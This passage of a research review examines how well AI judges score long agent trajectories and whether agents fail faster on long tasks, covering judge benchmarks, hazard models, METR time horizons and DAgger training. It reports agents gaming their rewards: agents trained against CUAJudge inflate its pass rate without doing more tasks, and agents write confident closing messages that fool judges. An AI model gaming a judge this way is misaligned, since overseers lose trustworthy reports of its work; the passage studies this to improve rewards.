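*Plan-RewardBench*, the benchmark in *Aligning Agents via Planning*, tests whether a model can pick the better of two attempts at the same task. It has 1,171 pairs of tool-using trajectories. A panel of language models set the labels, and two people independently judged 291 of the pairs, agreeing well (Cohen's κ between 0.71 and 0.86). Of the 21 models tested, six were scalar reward models, which score each trajectory separately. The others read both trajectories together and chose one. The best model averaged 70% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

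Accuracy was fairly stable for inputs below 4,000 tokens but fell sharply above 32,000, where several models did worse than guessing. This drop is weak evidence about how accurately models judge a single long trajectory. The longest trajectory in the benchmark has 29,622 tokens, including tool descriptions, so any input above 32,000 must contain two trajectories. A developer can avoid such inputs by scoring one trajectory at a time. The scalar models do this, and their accuracy declined more gradually. The benchmark probably has few pairs above 32,000 tokens, since the average trajectory is under 6,600 tokens in every category.

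The results by number of turns look quite different. The table gives the percentage of pairs judged correctly.

| Turns | Language models comparing both trajectories | Scalar reward models |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 60.2 | 56.8 |
| 6–15 | 62.5 | 58.0 |
| 16–20 | 71.8 | 64.8 |
| 21–30 | 64.2 | 57.8 |
| 31 or more | 65.8 | 52.0 |

The language models judged the longest trajectories more accurately than the shortest. The scalar models were most accurate at 16 to 20 turns and barely better than guessing above 30. The mix of tasks probably explains some of the low accuracy on short trajectories. Tasks that need no tools, or need tools the agent lacks, average only 2.2 turns, and they include the cases where judges tend to reward needless tool calls. So accuracy doesn't fall steadily with the number of turns here, but the scalar models' result above 30 turns is a bad sign for anyone training agents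 on their scores.

The evidence of a decline is stronger for judges that pass or fail a single attempt. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 vision-language models as judges of agents that operate a computer through its screen. Each judge read the full text of the agent's reasoning and actions but saw only the last five screenshots. On 1,019 attempts of up to 100 steps, the best judge, Claude Opus 4.8, agreed with the human labels 89.7% of the time. Across all judges, wrong acceptances outnumbered wrong rejections by three to one.

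In a separate test, Sun and colleagues measured accuracy by trajectory length on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks. They pooled the verdicts of eight judges and compared them with those of OSWorld's checking programs. On trajectories longer than 16 steps, accuracy fell from 0.76 to 0.57 and the false-positive rate rose from 0.20 to 0.37.

A false-positive rate is normally the share of failed attempts that a judge accepts. Here, 0.20 and 0.37 seem to be wrong acceptances as a share of all verdicts, because each is about 85% of the corresponding total error, close to the 88% of the judges' errors that are wrong acceptances. That share could have risen partly because more of the long attempts failed, giving the judges more failures to accept, but this can't explain the whole change. Wrong rejections also rose, from about 4% of verdicts to 6%. If the judges had been just as reliable on long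 attempts and more of those attempts had failed, wrong rejections would have become rarer, because there would have been fewer successes to reject.

Other judges score every step, and *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tests 20 language models on this task. Experts labeled 8,509 steps from 1,000 trajectories as helpful, neutral or harmful, and the models judged the same steps. On the longest quarter of trajectories in each of the four source datasets, accuracy on single steps fell by 3.8 to 13.5 percentage points, depending on the model. Accuracy at locating the first harmful step fell by 10.8 to 21.7 points.

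Accuracy at locating the first error should fall more with length, because the judge has to accept every step before the error and then flag the error itself. If it makes each of these decisions correctly 95% of the time, independently, it locates an error at step 4 81% of the time and an error at step 12 54% of the time. This measure can therefore fall even if the judge's accuracy per step stays the same.

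Of these measurements, the fall in step accuracy is the closest to a rising error per turn, but the labelling rule may exaggerate the fall. After marking a step as harmful, the experts also marked later steps that depended on it as harmful, until the agent corrected the mistake. A judge that misses one early mistake can therefore get many later steps wrong. The trajectories are also fairly short. About a quarter of those from GAIA, a set of research questions, reach 8 steps, and about a fifth of those from τ²-Bench, a set of customer-service conversations, reach 16.

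### What extra false positives do to the reward

Suppose an agent succeeds in 20 of 100 attempts, and the judge accepts 80% of the successes. If the judge also accepts 20% of the failures, it rewards 16 successes and 16 failures, so 50% of the rewarded attempts succeeded. If it accepts 37% of the failures, it rewards 16 successes and about 30 failures, and the share falls to 35%.

This calculation treats the OSWorld figures as rates among failed attempts. If they are shares of all verdicts, the judge rewards 20 failures in the first case and 37 in the second, and true successes fall from 44% to 30% of rewarded attempts.

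Longer tasks also tend to have fewer successes, which makes the reward less reliable even if the judge is just as accurate. If the agent succeeds in only 10% of attempts and the judge still accepts 20% of failures, 31% of the attempts it rewards are successes. If the judge also gets worse and accepts 37% of failures, the share falls to 19%. In Sun and colleagues' main test, Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 91% of successes and rejected 89% of failures, but at a success rate of 20%, about a third of the attempts it rewarded would still be failures.

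An agent can still learn to succeed from a judge that rewards some failures. If p is the agent's success rate, its average learned reward in the example is 0.20 + 0.60p with the more accurate judge and 0.37 + 0.43p with the less accurate one. Both rise with p, so training favours success, although the less accurate judge gives a weaker signal.

This holds only if the judge's error rates don't depend on how the agent behaves. An agent that learned to make its failures look as convincing as its successes would earn an average reward of 0.80, the same as an agent that succeeded every time. The agent can learn to do this only if the judge's wrong acceptances follow a pattern rather than occurring at random.

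### Why long attempts may be harder to judge

Sun and colleagues attribute the decline on OSWorld to missing evidence, because the last five screenshots cannot confirm that a long task is complete. For example, the final screenshots may show that the agent saved a spreadsheet, but not whether it entered the right formula 40 steps earlier. Their other experiments don't establish whether this explanation is correct. When they varied the number of final screenshots from 1 to 16, accuracy changed by only two or three points, with no trend. But they didn't report these results separately for long attempts, where extra screenshots should matter most.

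The judges relied much more on the agent's text than on the screenshots. Removing the agent's reasoning and actions lowered accuracy by 7.2 points on average and changed 22.7% of the verdicts. Changing which screenshots the judges saw changed only 5–7%, no more than the 6–9% that changed when a judge rescored the same input with random sampling. In one failed attempt, the agent never ran a required "git status" command, but its account of its work read as if the task were complete, and several judges accepted it. Training could exploit this pattern of errors, because an agent can learn to write a more confident closing message.

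*SeekJudge* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether longer input in itself makes a judge less accurate, and found that for the judge tested, the harm came from competing content and not from length alone. The test used 123 attempts whose outcome was clear from a single screenshot. The judge always saw that screenshot, plus either other screenshots from the same attempt or meaningless images that took up the same number of tokens. Performance was measured by F1, which combines precision (the share of accepted attempts that truly succeeded) with recall (the share of successes that the judge accepted). F1 fell from 68 to 61 as more real screenshots were added. With meaningless images, it stayed level at first and then rose.

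The real screenshots also made the judge more lenient. Precision, which fell from 50% to 35% in the example above, fell here from 56% to 45%, while recall rose slightly. Showing a judge more of a trajectory can therefore make its rewards less reliable, even when the decisive evidence is included. The test covered only one judge, built on an 8-billion-parameter model, and stronger models may do better.

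The tasks that produce long trajectories may also be harder to judge. In Sun and colleagues' data, failed attempts were markedly longer than successful ones, and a lenient judge makes more mistakes on any group that contains more failures. AgentProcessBench shows that difficulty matters even when length changes little. GAIA trajectories are only one to three steps longer on average than those from HotpotQA, an easier set of questions. Yet Qwen3-4B, a small model, had 22.8 points lower step accuracy on GAIA, while the much stronger Gemini 3 Flash had 2.9 points lower.

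A researcher could isolate the effect of length by adding steps to finished attempts without changing the outcome, then having the same judge score both versions. The closest test, by Wan and colleagues, varied the number of screenshots the judge saw rather than the number of steps the agent took.

Some of the apparent errors may also be mistakes by the checking programs. On about 1,000 trajectories from another benchmark, Wan and colleagues found 71 where a strong judge and the programmed rules disagreed. A person who didn't know which verdict came from the judge agreed with it on 48 of them. The judges' true accuracy on long OSWorld attempts may therefore be higher than 0.57. If the programs also make more mistakes on long tasks, that could explain part of the decline.

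### Training against a trajectory judge

Wan and colleagues also measured how much agents learn to exploit a judge during training. They trained Qwen3-VL-8B, a small vision-language model, on OSWorld tasks in a web browser, a presentation program and the operating system, with a separate agent for each. During 75 steps of reinforcement learning, both the reward being used and OSWorld's checking program marked every attempt as a pass or a fail. If the judge's pass rate rises faster than the program's, the agent may be learning to satisfy the judge without completing more tasks.

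The table gives averages over the three kinds of task. The middle columns show how many percentage points each pass rate rose during training, and the last column shows success on separate test tasks, measured by the checking program.

| Reward used in training | Rise in pass rate under that reward | Rise under the checking program | Success on test tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking program | 16.0 | 16.0 | 30.2% |
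| SeekJudge | 13.7 | 9.5 | 31.6% |
| CUAJudge | 30.1 | 5.1 | 25.1% |
| OS-Themis | 7.9 | 5.0 | 25.6% |

CUAJudge, which reads many screenshots at once, shows the clearest exploitation. The program confirmed only 5.1 of the 30.1 points that the agents gained under this judge. Before training, CUAJudge's pass rate was 7.4 points lower than the program's, but by the end it was 17.7 points higher. A developer who checked the judge only on the untrained agent's attempts would have had no reason to expect this leniency. The decomposition of reward error describes the same problem, where a reward model is accurate on old trajectories but overrates those that training finds.

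OS-Themis, a judge made of several cooperating models, was stricter than the program throughout, and the agents hardly exploited it. But they also learned little, so a small gap between the judge's and the program's pass rates doesn't show that a reward is useful.

The damage from CUAJudge wasn't consistent across models. When the starting model was UI-TARS-1.5-7B, agents trained on CUAJudge succeeded on 24.5% of test tasks, compared with 22.9% for those trained on the checking program. Wan and colleagues report the gap between the judge's and the program's verdicts only for Qwen3-VL-8B, so it isn't clear whether the UI-TARS agents exploited CUAJudge less or learned useful behaviour despite exploiting it. The experiment also didn't compare tasks of different lengths, so it can't show whether exploitation grows with the horizon. The counselling agent that learned to open its replies with "Okay"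 also exploited its reward over several turns, but its conversations were short too.

A flawed judge can still help when the agent has less opportunity to exploit it. *Aligning Agents via Planning* had judges pick one of four attempts by a fixed agent on BFCL, a test of tool use. Random choice scored 49.3, and always picking the best attempt would have scored 61.5. Qwen-Plus, the judge with the highest average on Plan-RewardBench, reached 55.1, about half the possible improvement. A judge that scored close to chance on Plan-RewardBench barely improved on random choice. The agent wasn't trained on the judges' choices, so it couldn't learn which failures they accept.

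### Better judges

One remedy is to train the judge to recognise failures that look like successes. Sun and colleagues trained OS-Shepherd-9B, a small open judge, on about 100,000 examples, then trained it further on such failures. After the extra training, it rejected 86% of failures, up from 60%, but accepted 87% of successes, down from 99%. For an agent that succeeds 20% of the time, these changes would raise the share of rewarded attempts that truly succeeded from 38% to 61%. On a harder subset, the judge still accepted 42% of the failures.

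Adding more judges helped less. A majority vote of the three best judges was only about one point more accurate than the best judge alone, because the judges tended to misjudge the same attempts. For 99% of attempts, at least one judge in the pool was right, but a vote could not identify which one.

Cost limits the use of stronger judges in training. Sun and colleagues estimate that even a modest run needs 51,200 verdicts, which would cost about $4,000 with Claude Opus 4.8 and $68 with OS-Shepherd-9B.

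SeekJudge, the system that Wan and colleagues built, looks for the evidence it needs instead of reading a fixed set of screenshots. A single model with 9 billion parameters plays every role:

1. For each step, it compares the screenshots before and after the action and writes a short note on what changed. It also identifies what the agent clicked or typed into.
2. It reads the resulting text timeline and decides whether there is enough evidence for a verdict.
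3. If there isn't, it picks a screenshot, asks a specific question about it, and adds the answer to what it knows. It can do this for up to eight rounds.

The model never receives more than two images at a time, which avoids the interference that Wan and colleagues found in their padding test. Its largest input also grows slowly, reaching about 12,000 tokens for an attempt with 52 screenshots, compared with 80,000 for CUAJudge. The notes come from the screenshots and recorded actions, so the verdict should depend less on the agent's account of its success.

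On AgentRewardBench, a set of web tasks with human labels, SeekJudge reached an F1 of 76.6, compared with 62.6 for CUAJudge and 67.1 for programmed rules. On Wan and colleagues' own benchmark of 278 attempts, which they selected because the outcomes were hard to determine, SeekJudge scored 74.2, compared with 68.5 for CUAJudge and 82.2 for an independent human expert.

Agents trained on SeekJudge also did better on the test tasks than agents trained on the checking program that measured test success. The advantage averaged 3.3 points across two starting models and three kinds of task, with a standard error of 1.15. Part of this advantage probably comes from SeekJudge's graded scores, since the program gives only a pass or a fail. But when Wan and colleagues reduced SeekJudge's scores to pass or fail in one setting, agents trained on them still succeeded on 35.9% of test tasks, compared with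 30.4% for agents trained on the program.

Wan and colleagues don't report accuracy by number of steps, so these results don't show that looking for evidence solves the problem of length. In a test with larger models in the same roles, removing the rounds of questions only lowered F1 on whole attempts from 74.9 to 72.6, so much of the performance must come from other parts of the system.

SeekJudge also can't find evidence missing from the screenshots. If an agent changes a file and never reopens it, questions about the screenshots won't reveal the file's contents. Wan and colleagues mention two other systems, ProRe and VAGEN, that probe the live environment after the agent has finished. Such a judge could open the file, provided the environment still exists when it judges the run.

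## Do agents fail on long tasks faster than a constant error rate predicts?

If errors in a learned reward compound, an agent trained on that reward should become more likely to make a fatal mistake as a task goes on. It helps to check whether agents show this pattern before asking whether the reward causes it.

The baseline is the null model from the opening section, in which mistakes are independent and the agent never recovers from one. If the agent gets each turn right with probability p, it gets all H turns right with probability p^H, so its success rate falls to s after ln(s)/ln(p) turns. The success rate therefore falls to about half at 69 turns for an agent that gets 99% of turns right, and at 693 turns for one that gets 99.9% right.

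The hazard is the chance of a fatal mistake on the next turn, given that none has happened yet. The Weibull curve is a common way to let the hazard vary. Under it, the chance of surviving t turns is exp(−(t/s)^k), where s sets the time scale. The hazard is constant if k is 1, falls during the task if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. The table compares three agents that all succeed half the time on 69-turn tasks.

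| Hazard | 35 turns | 69 turns | 138 turns | 276 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falling (k = 0.6) | 63% | 50% | 35% | 20% |
| Constant (k = 1) | 70% | 50% | 25% | 6% |
| Rising (k = 1.5) | 78% | 50% | 14% | 0.4% |

If success falls faster with task length than a constant error rate predicts, this suggests that agents are more likely to fail on later turns, perhaps because the history has become long or the last steps are the hardest. A slower fall suggests that the agent corrects some of its mistakes or learns about the task as it goes.

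Slower decay can also come from mixing easy and hard tasks. Suppose half the tasks have a hazard of 3% per turn and the other half 0.1%. The agent succeeds on 58% of tasks at 50 turns and 48% at 100, although a constant hazard that matched the 58% would predict 34%. The hazard is constant within every task, but it seems to fall overall because most attempts that survive to turn 50 are on easy tasks.

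### A task with nothing to plan

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) removed most of these complications by giving the model both the plan and the knowledge it needed. The prompt contained a dictionary that matched common five-letter words to integers between −99 and 99. On each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Every turn was equally hard, and the models answered without reasoning first.

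All but the two smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. Yet even the best model, Qwen3-32B, made at least one mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its attempts. A constant error rate would imply an accuracy of about 95.5% per turn, well below its first-turn accuracy.

Accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong, so the fall wasn't just one early mistake carried forward. Larger models stayed accurate for many more turns, although the task required no extra knowledge.

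To find out why accuracy fell, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, varied the share that were wrong, and measured the model's accuracy at turn 100. Even with no errors in the history, accuracy was lower than on the first turn, which they attribute to the longer context. Adding errors lowered it further, an effect they call self-conditioning. They suggest that a model trained to predict likely text continues a history full of mistakes with more mistakes.

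Model size helped with only one of these problems. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfectly accurate at turn 100 when the history contained no errors, but their accuracy still fell as the share of errors in the history rose.

Self-conditioning cannot explain why flawless attempts become rare, because the history contains no errors until the first mistake. It matters for tasks that can still succeed after a few mistakes. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of a mistake on each turn when its history is clean, and each earlier mistake raises that chance by one percentage point. The chance of a flawless run over H turns is still 0.99^H, but the expected number of mistakes compounds, reaching 0.6 over 50 turns and 1.7 over 100, compared with 0.5 and 1 without self-conditioning.

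Reasoning before each answer removed the effect. At turn 100, the accuracy of Qwen3's reasoning models stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations, but their experiment doesn't distinguish between them. Reinforcement learning may have taught these models to aim for a correct answer instead of a likely continuation, or earlier turns may influence the models less because the software deletes their old reasoning. Showing non-reasoning models only the most recent turns also helped, but that works only when the task doesn't depend on older turns.

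Reasoning also let models do far more in a single turn. Even very large models could not reliably add more than six numbers at once without it. GPT-5 with reasoning added 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, and Claude Sonnet 4 added 432. If errors were independent, these figures would mean one mistake in about 9,800 steps for GPT-5 and one in about 1,900 for Claude.

Something like self-conditioning also appears in more realistic tasks. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and judged that the agent had repeated or built on its own earlier mistakes in about 20% of failures on GAIA, 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks in a text world). These labels are subjective, and they cover only failed attempts, so they don't show how often an agent makes such a mistake and recovers.

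### The same steps inside a longer task

Reasoning models can still do worse as tasks lengthen. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) gave Qwen3-8B, with reasoning switched on, chains of small calculations in which each step used the previous result. The 24-step version of each problem was the first half of the 48-step version. The model tried each of 100 problems eight times at each length, writing out the whole chain in one response each time.

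It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 attempts at the short version, but in 573 of 800 at the long one. The steps were identical, so their difficulty can't explain the difference of 15.5 percentage points. Three repetitions with new problems or different sampling settings gave differences of 9.5 to 14 points. For another model, gpt-oss-20b, the difference on the first 48 steps of a 96-step chain was 31.5 points.

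Most of the effect on Qwen3-8B came from the prompt, which had to list twice as many coefficients for the longer chain. These lists added only 144 tokens. On gpt-oss-20b, they accounted for about half of the effect.

Zhao also compared the two halves of the long chains. If the error rate per step were constant, the chance of getting all 48 steps right would be the square of the chance of getting the first 24 right. Qwen3-8B's actual success rate was 50 to 63 percentage points lower than that, and gpt-oss-20b's, over 96 steps, was 13 points lower. So on at least some problems, the models failed faster in the second half than in the first.

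When Qwen3-8B received the correct result of step 24 and did steps 25 to 48 as a new task, its error rate returned to roughly what it had been on short chains. The later steps were therefore not inherently harder. But the restart both shortened the lists and removed the model's earlier reasoning, so it doesn't show which change lowered the error rate.

This is the clearest evidence that models can do worse than the constant-error baseline when difficulty is held fixed. It comes from two fairly small models doing arithmetic in a single response, with no tools and no replies from an environment.

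### Accurate steps and failed tasks

*LUMINA* (Rakhsha, Hehn and colleagues, 2026) compared accuracy per step with success on the whole task in three simple games where a program can work out the best action at every point. In ListWorld, the agent removes items from a list until it matches a target. In TreeWorld, it searches a branching structure for a particular value. In GridWorld, it crosses a grid with holes in it. A step counts as accurate if it is one of the best actions available.

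Success rates on long tasks were low despite high accuracy per step, which Rakhsha and colleagues take as a sign that compounding errors are a major challenge. But a constant error rate predicts the same pattern. An agent with 95% accuracy per step completes 30 steps without a mistake only 21% of the time. Showing that errors compound in the stricter sense would require a success rate below p^H, or accuracy that falls from step to step.

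The rules of each game also affect how much damage a mistake does, so the same accuracy per step can lead to very different success rates. An agent in ListWorld can't put back an item it wrongly removed, so one mistake ruins the task. In TreeWorld, looking in the wrong place wastes only a turn. If a search needs 30 correct steps and the agent has 40 turns, 95% accuracy per step is almost always enough.

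Rakhsha and colleagues also gave the agents perfect help with one skill at a time. They gave the agents the next step of an optimal plan, gave them the current state of the game, or replaced the history with a short summary. Help with planning consistently improved success. The value of the other two kinds of help depended on the game and the model, so context length is unlikely to be the only cause of failure.

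### Lost ability and lost consistency in conversations

In a conversation, the difficulty often comes from information that arrives late. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) split 600 complete instructions into pieces that a simulated user revealed one message at a time. For example, a maths problem about making 60 snowballs began with a vague question about when a boy would be ready for a snowball fight. Later messages told the model how fast he made snowballs and how many melted.

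Across 15 models and six kinds of task, average performance was 39% lower when the instruction was split across several messages than when the model received it all at once. Models kept 95% of their original performance when they received all the pieces in a single message, so splitting the text doesn't explain most of the drop.

Each model attempted each instruction ten times, which let Laban and Hayashi separate ability from consistency. They measured ability as the 90th percentile of a model's scores on an instruction, and inconsistency as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Ability fell 16% on average, while inconsistency rose 112%. In the split conversations, a model's good and bad attempts at the same instruction differed by about 50 points out of 100.

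This means the models could usually still do the task, but succeeded much less often. But the measure exaggerates the contrast, because four of the six tasks were scored pass or fail. If a model's success rate on an instruction fell from 95% to 50%, its 90th percentile would stay at 100 while its 10th percentile dropped to 0. That would look like a pure loss of consistency, whatever caused the extra failures.

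Laban and Hayashi found that models often answered before they had enough information, filled the gaps with guesses and then kept those answers. Repeating the facts only partly helped. When a last message restated everything the user had said, GPT-4o's score rose from 59 to 77, but it scored 91 when it received the same pieces in a single message with no earlier conversation. The earlier conversation accounts for the remaining 14 points, since the model had all the information in both cases.

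The damage doesn't seem to grow much with the number of turns. For 31 of the instructions, Laban and Hayashi varied the number of pieces from one to eight. Both models they tested, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, became much less reliable with two pieces, and splitting the instruction further made little difference. This looks more like a single large loss when a conversation starts without the full instruction than a constant error rate per message. If every extra message had a 30% chance of derailing the conversation, 70% of two-message conversations would stay on track but only 8% of eight-message ones.

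The two reasoning models in the study, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the others. Their replies were about a third longer, and longer replies tended to contain more assumptions. This is consistent with the results of Sinha and colleagues, whose task supplied all the information the models needed. Reasoning can keep a model from copying its earlier arithmetic mistakes even if it doesn't make the model wait for missing facts before answering.

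In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that the models misunderstand what the user wants and have not lost any capability. They report that a method aimed at this misunderstanding recovered much of the lost performance.

### Do agents have a half-life?

The best-known data on long tasks comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR measures a task's length by how long a skilled person takes to complete it. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which a fitted curve predicts the agent will succeed half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced this measure and found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

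Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, showed that a constant hazard for each minute of human time fits the results about as well as METR's own curve, which has an extra parameter. With a constant hazard, each agent would have a half-life, doubling the length of a task would square the chance of success, and the horizon for 80% success would be 0.32 times the horizon for 50%. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet the two horizons were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise.

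Ord changed his mind in February 2026. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepted a new analysis that fitted Weibull curves to METR's data and found k below 1 for every model, typically about 0.6. For people, k was about 0.37. The original METR paper's results also imply a k below 1 for models, because its 80% horizons were roughly a fifth of its 50% horizons, which corresponds to a k of about 0.7. If these estimates are right, an agent's chance of failing at any given moment falls as a task goes on, and a person's falls more steeply.

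But each point on METR's curve comes from different tasks, so the apparent decline in hazard could come entirely from mixing easy and hard ones. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to his first paper. Zhao proves that mixing can produce an apparent decline even when the hazard rises within every task. If tasks differ in difficulty by a constant factor and the mix of difficulties is the same at every length, a Weibull curve with k = 0.6 shows only that k within tasks is at least 0.6.

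According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 has a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had an even chance on every task, all six attempts would have ended the same way on only 3% of tasks. Much of the curve therefore reflects which tasks GPT-5 can do, and is weak evidence of how far into a task it gets before failing.

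Repeated attempts can help to distinguish a constant hazard from one that rises within tasks. If each task has its own constant hazard, succeeding twice at a one-hour task is as likely as succeeding once at an equally difficult two-hour task. The horizon for two successes should then be half the horizon for one. If the hazard rises within tasks, the two horizons should be closer together, because one long attempt is riskier than two attempts half as long.

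Zhao applied this test to METR's data for models with horizons of at least 100 minutes. The horizon for one success was typically only about 1.3 times the horizon for two successes in the older dataset and 1.4 times in the newer one, which suggests a rising hazard. Zhao also cites an analysis in which the horizon for one success was 2.3 to 2.4 times the horizon for four, whereas a constant hazard would make it 4 times as long.

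These results are fragile. In the newer data, nine of the ten leading models had confidence intervals that excluded a constant hazard, but none did when Zhao used only the tasks that people had been timed on. The test also assumes that the start of a long task is no harder than a short task, which was false in Zhao's arithmetic experiment. If long tasks are harder from the start, the hazard will appear to rise within tasks even if it is constant within each one.

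Human time is also an uneven measure of difficulty for an AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that difficulty hardly increases between 2 and 30 minutes of human time but rises steadily outside that range. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A hazard per human minute also can't be read as a hazard per turn, because agents often take fewer actions than people do, according to METR.

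### Horizons keep growing

Agents can now manage much longer tasks, whether or not they fail faster than a constant error rate predicts. METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can manage doubles about every 3.6 months.

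This growth is compatible with each model having a constant error rate throughout a task, with newer models having lower rates. In the constant-rate baseline, halving the error rate roughly doubles the number of turns an agent can manage. Going from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 59-minute horizon to a 40-hour week would require the error rate to fall from about 1.2% to 0.03% per minute of human working time. The comparison is rough because METR has changed its tasks, and its earlier set could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

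Growth in horizons doesn't rule out a rising hazard either. If a model takes ten times as long to reach every level of failure, its horizon is ten times longer, but its curve has the same shape. Ord observes that k changed little as models improved, and that nearly all the progress came from a lower hazard throughout the task. The growth does show that a fixed number of turns is not a lasting barrier.

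Progress is uneven, and rewards may be part of the reason. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models did worse on work that requires judgement. METR's staff thought none of the evaluations designed by models were useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning is easiest where a program can check the answer, so poor rewards may be holding models back on other tasks. But judgement tasks may simply be harder, or the models may have had less practice at them.

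### What would show that the reward was at fault

None of these studies varied the reward used in training, and a weak model trained on a perfect reward could produce any of the same curves, so the results can't show that errors in the reward caused the failures on long tasks. Long prompts explain much of the loss in Zhao's experiment. The conversations that Laban and Hayashi studied lacked crucial information at the start, and METR's long tasks may be harder for reasons other than length.

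Answering too soon is the most plausible sign of a bad reward, because a rater who sees only one reply may prefer a complete answer over a clarifying question. But a model could also learn this habit from its pretraining text, or from training on problems that always came with full instructions. To separate these causes, researchers have to train models on different rewards, as in the clean test from the opening section, which uses an agent trained on the true reward as the control.

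A game such as ListWorld would suit this test, because a program can give the correct score for every action. A researcher could train several copies of one model on the same tasks, with the same amount of training. One copy would learn from the correct scores, and the others from scores with systematic rather than random errors planted at known rates, such as 5%, 10% and 20% of turns. Another copy could learn from an ordinary reward model, whose errors may be quite different from the planted ones.

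All the copies would then attempt the same tasks at 50 and 100 turns, with each shorter task forming the first half of a longer one. The effect of the flawed scores is the amount they add to the hazard. Suppose the correctly trained copy's hazard rises from 1% early in the task to 2% late in it, and a flawed copy's rises from 1.5% to 2.5%. Both copies do worse than the constant-error baseline, but the flawed reward adds the same 0.5 percentage points throughout, so its effect accumulates without compounding. If the flawed copy's hazard instead rises from 1.5% to 4%, the added hazard grows from 0.5 percentage points to 2, and the effect compounds.

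If the reward is responsible, the added risk should also increase with the rate of planted errors. Each copy needs many attempts at each task. A copy that fails often will have already failed most of the hard tasks by turn 75, so its surviving attempts will make it look safer than it is.

To test how the flawed reward causes harm, the researcher could have the flawed copy continue at turn 50 from a history that the correctly trained copy produced. If the extra risk disappears, the flawed reward did its harm by leading the agent into bad situations. If the risk remains, the reward has made the agent's choices worse even when the earlier turns went well.

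## Does training on the agent's own trajectories stop errors from growing?

DAgger keeps imitation errors from compounding if mistakes are easy to repair, but it needs an expert to give the correct action in the states the learner reaches. For a language-model agent, that expert can be a stronger model. Reinforcement learning also trains on the agent's own trajectories, but it scores what the agent did instead of giving it the correct action.

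### A teacher that takes some of the turns

Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, trained two small student models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, to fix bugs in code repositories. The teacher was Qwen3-Coder-30B, a larger model specialised in coding. Training has five rounds, and each works as follows:

1. The student and the teacher share the work on 512 bugs. Before every turn, a random draw decides which of them acts.
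2. Whichever model acts, the teacher also writes down the action it would take after that history.
3. The software discards attempts that end without a valid patch.
4. The student trains on the remaining attempts, learning to reproduce the teacher's answer at every turn.

The teacher takes every turn in the first round, 80% of turns in the second and 60% in each of the last three. It keeps some turns throughout because a weak student working alone soon gets stuck and learns little from corrections after that.

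The drawback is that the training histories only partly reflect how the student behaves when it takes every turn, as it does in use. When it has a 40% chance of taking each turn, its runs of consecutive turns last 1.7 turns on average, and the chance that it takes any given ten turns in a row is about one in 10,000. Discarding attempts without a patch also removes many of those in which the student was most lost. The histories therefore contain scattered student mistakes, but few long stretches in which one mistake leads to another.

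A second version of the method does produce such stretches. The student works alone for a random number of turns, up to 40, and then the teacher finishes the task. The teacher still labels every turn.

Li and colleagues compared both versions with three other methods. Supervised fine-tuning is ordinary behaviour cloning, here on 684 attempts in which the teacher fixed the bug. GRPO, the reinforcement learning method, samples several attempts at the same task and makes the actions in the better-scoring attempts more probable. In on-policy distillation, the student completes each attempt alone, and the teacher then computes a probability for each token the student wrote. Training favours tokens to which the teacher assigns a higher probability than the student does. Many commercial providers don't release these probabilities, whereas DAgger needs only the teacher's text.

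The table gives the percentage of bugs fixed on SWE-bench Verified, which is useful here only for comparing the methods with one another.

| Training | 4B student | 8B student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2 | 7.7 |
| GRPO | 11.6 | 8.2 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 22.9 | 23.4 |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4 | 26.2 |
| Student starts, teacher finishes | 24.5 | 27.3 |
| DAgger with mixed turns | 27.3 | 29.8 |

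DAgger with mixed turns beat the best of the three other methods by 3.9 points on the smaller student model and 3.6 on the larger. The test used 466 bugs, so each score has a standard error of about 2 points, and neither lead is conclusive by itself. But the method also came first for both student models on 100 bugs held out from the training collection.

The methods didn't all train on the same data. GRPO used only 293 bugs, so its poor result is weak evidence about reinforcement learning in general. In a separate comparison, the other methods trained on equal numbers of samples. With about 3,000 samples, the 4B student fixed 20% of a 100-bug subset after DAgger and 13% after on-policy distillation, which is consistent with the argument that a weak student shouldn't act alone at the start of training. With the largest number of samples, DAgger reached 26% and supervised fine-tuning reached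 19%.

### Measuring covariate shift

To measure covariate shift, Li and colleagues let the 4B student work alone on 100 bugs. They computed the KL divergence of its next-token probabilities from the teacher's on the histories it reached, averaged over tokens. During supervised fine-tuning, the divergence fell from about 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to 0.126. With DAgger, it fell to about 0.10 and stayed there.

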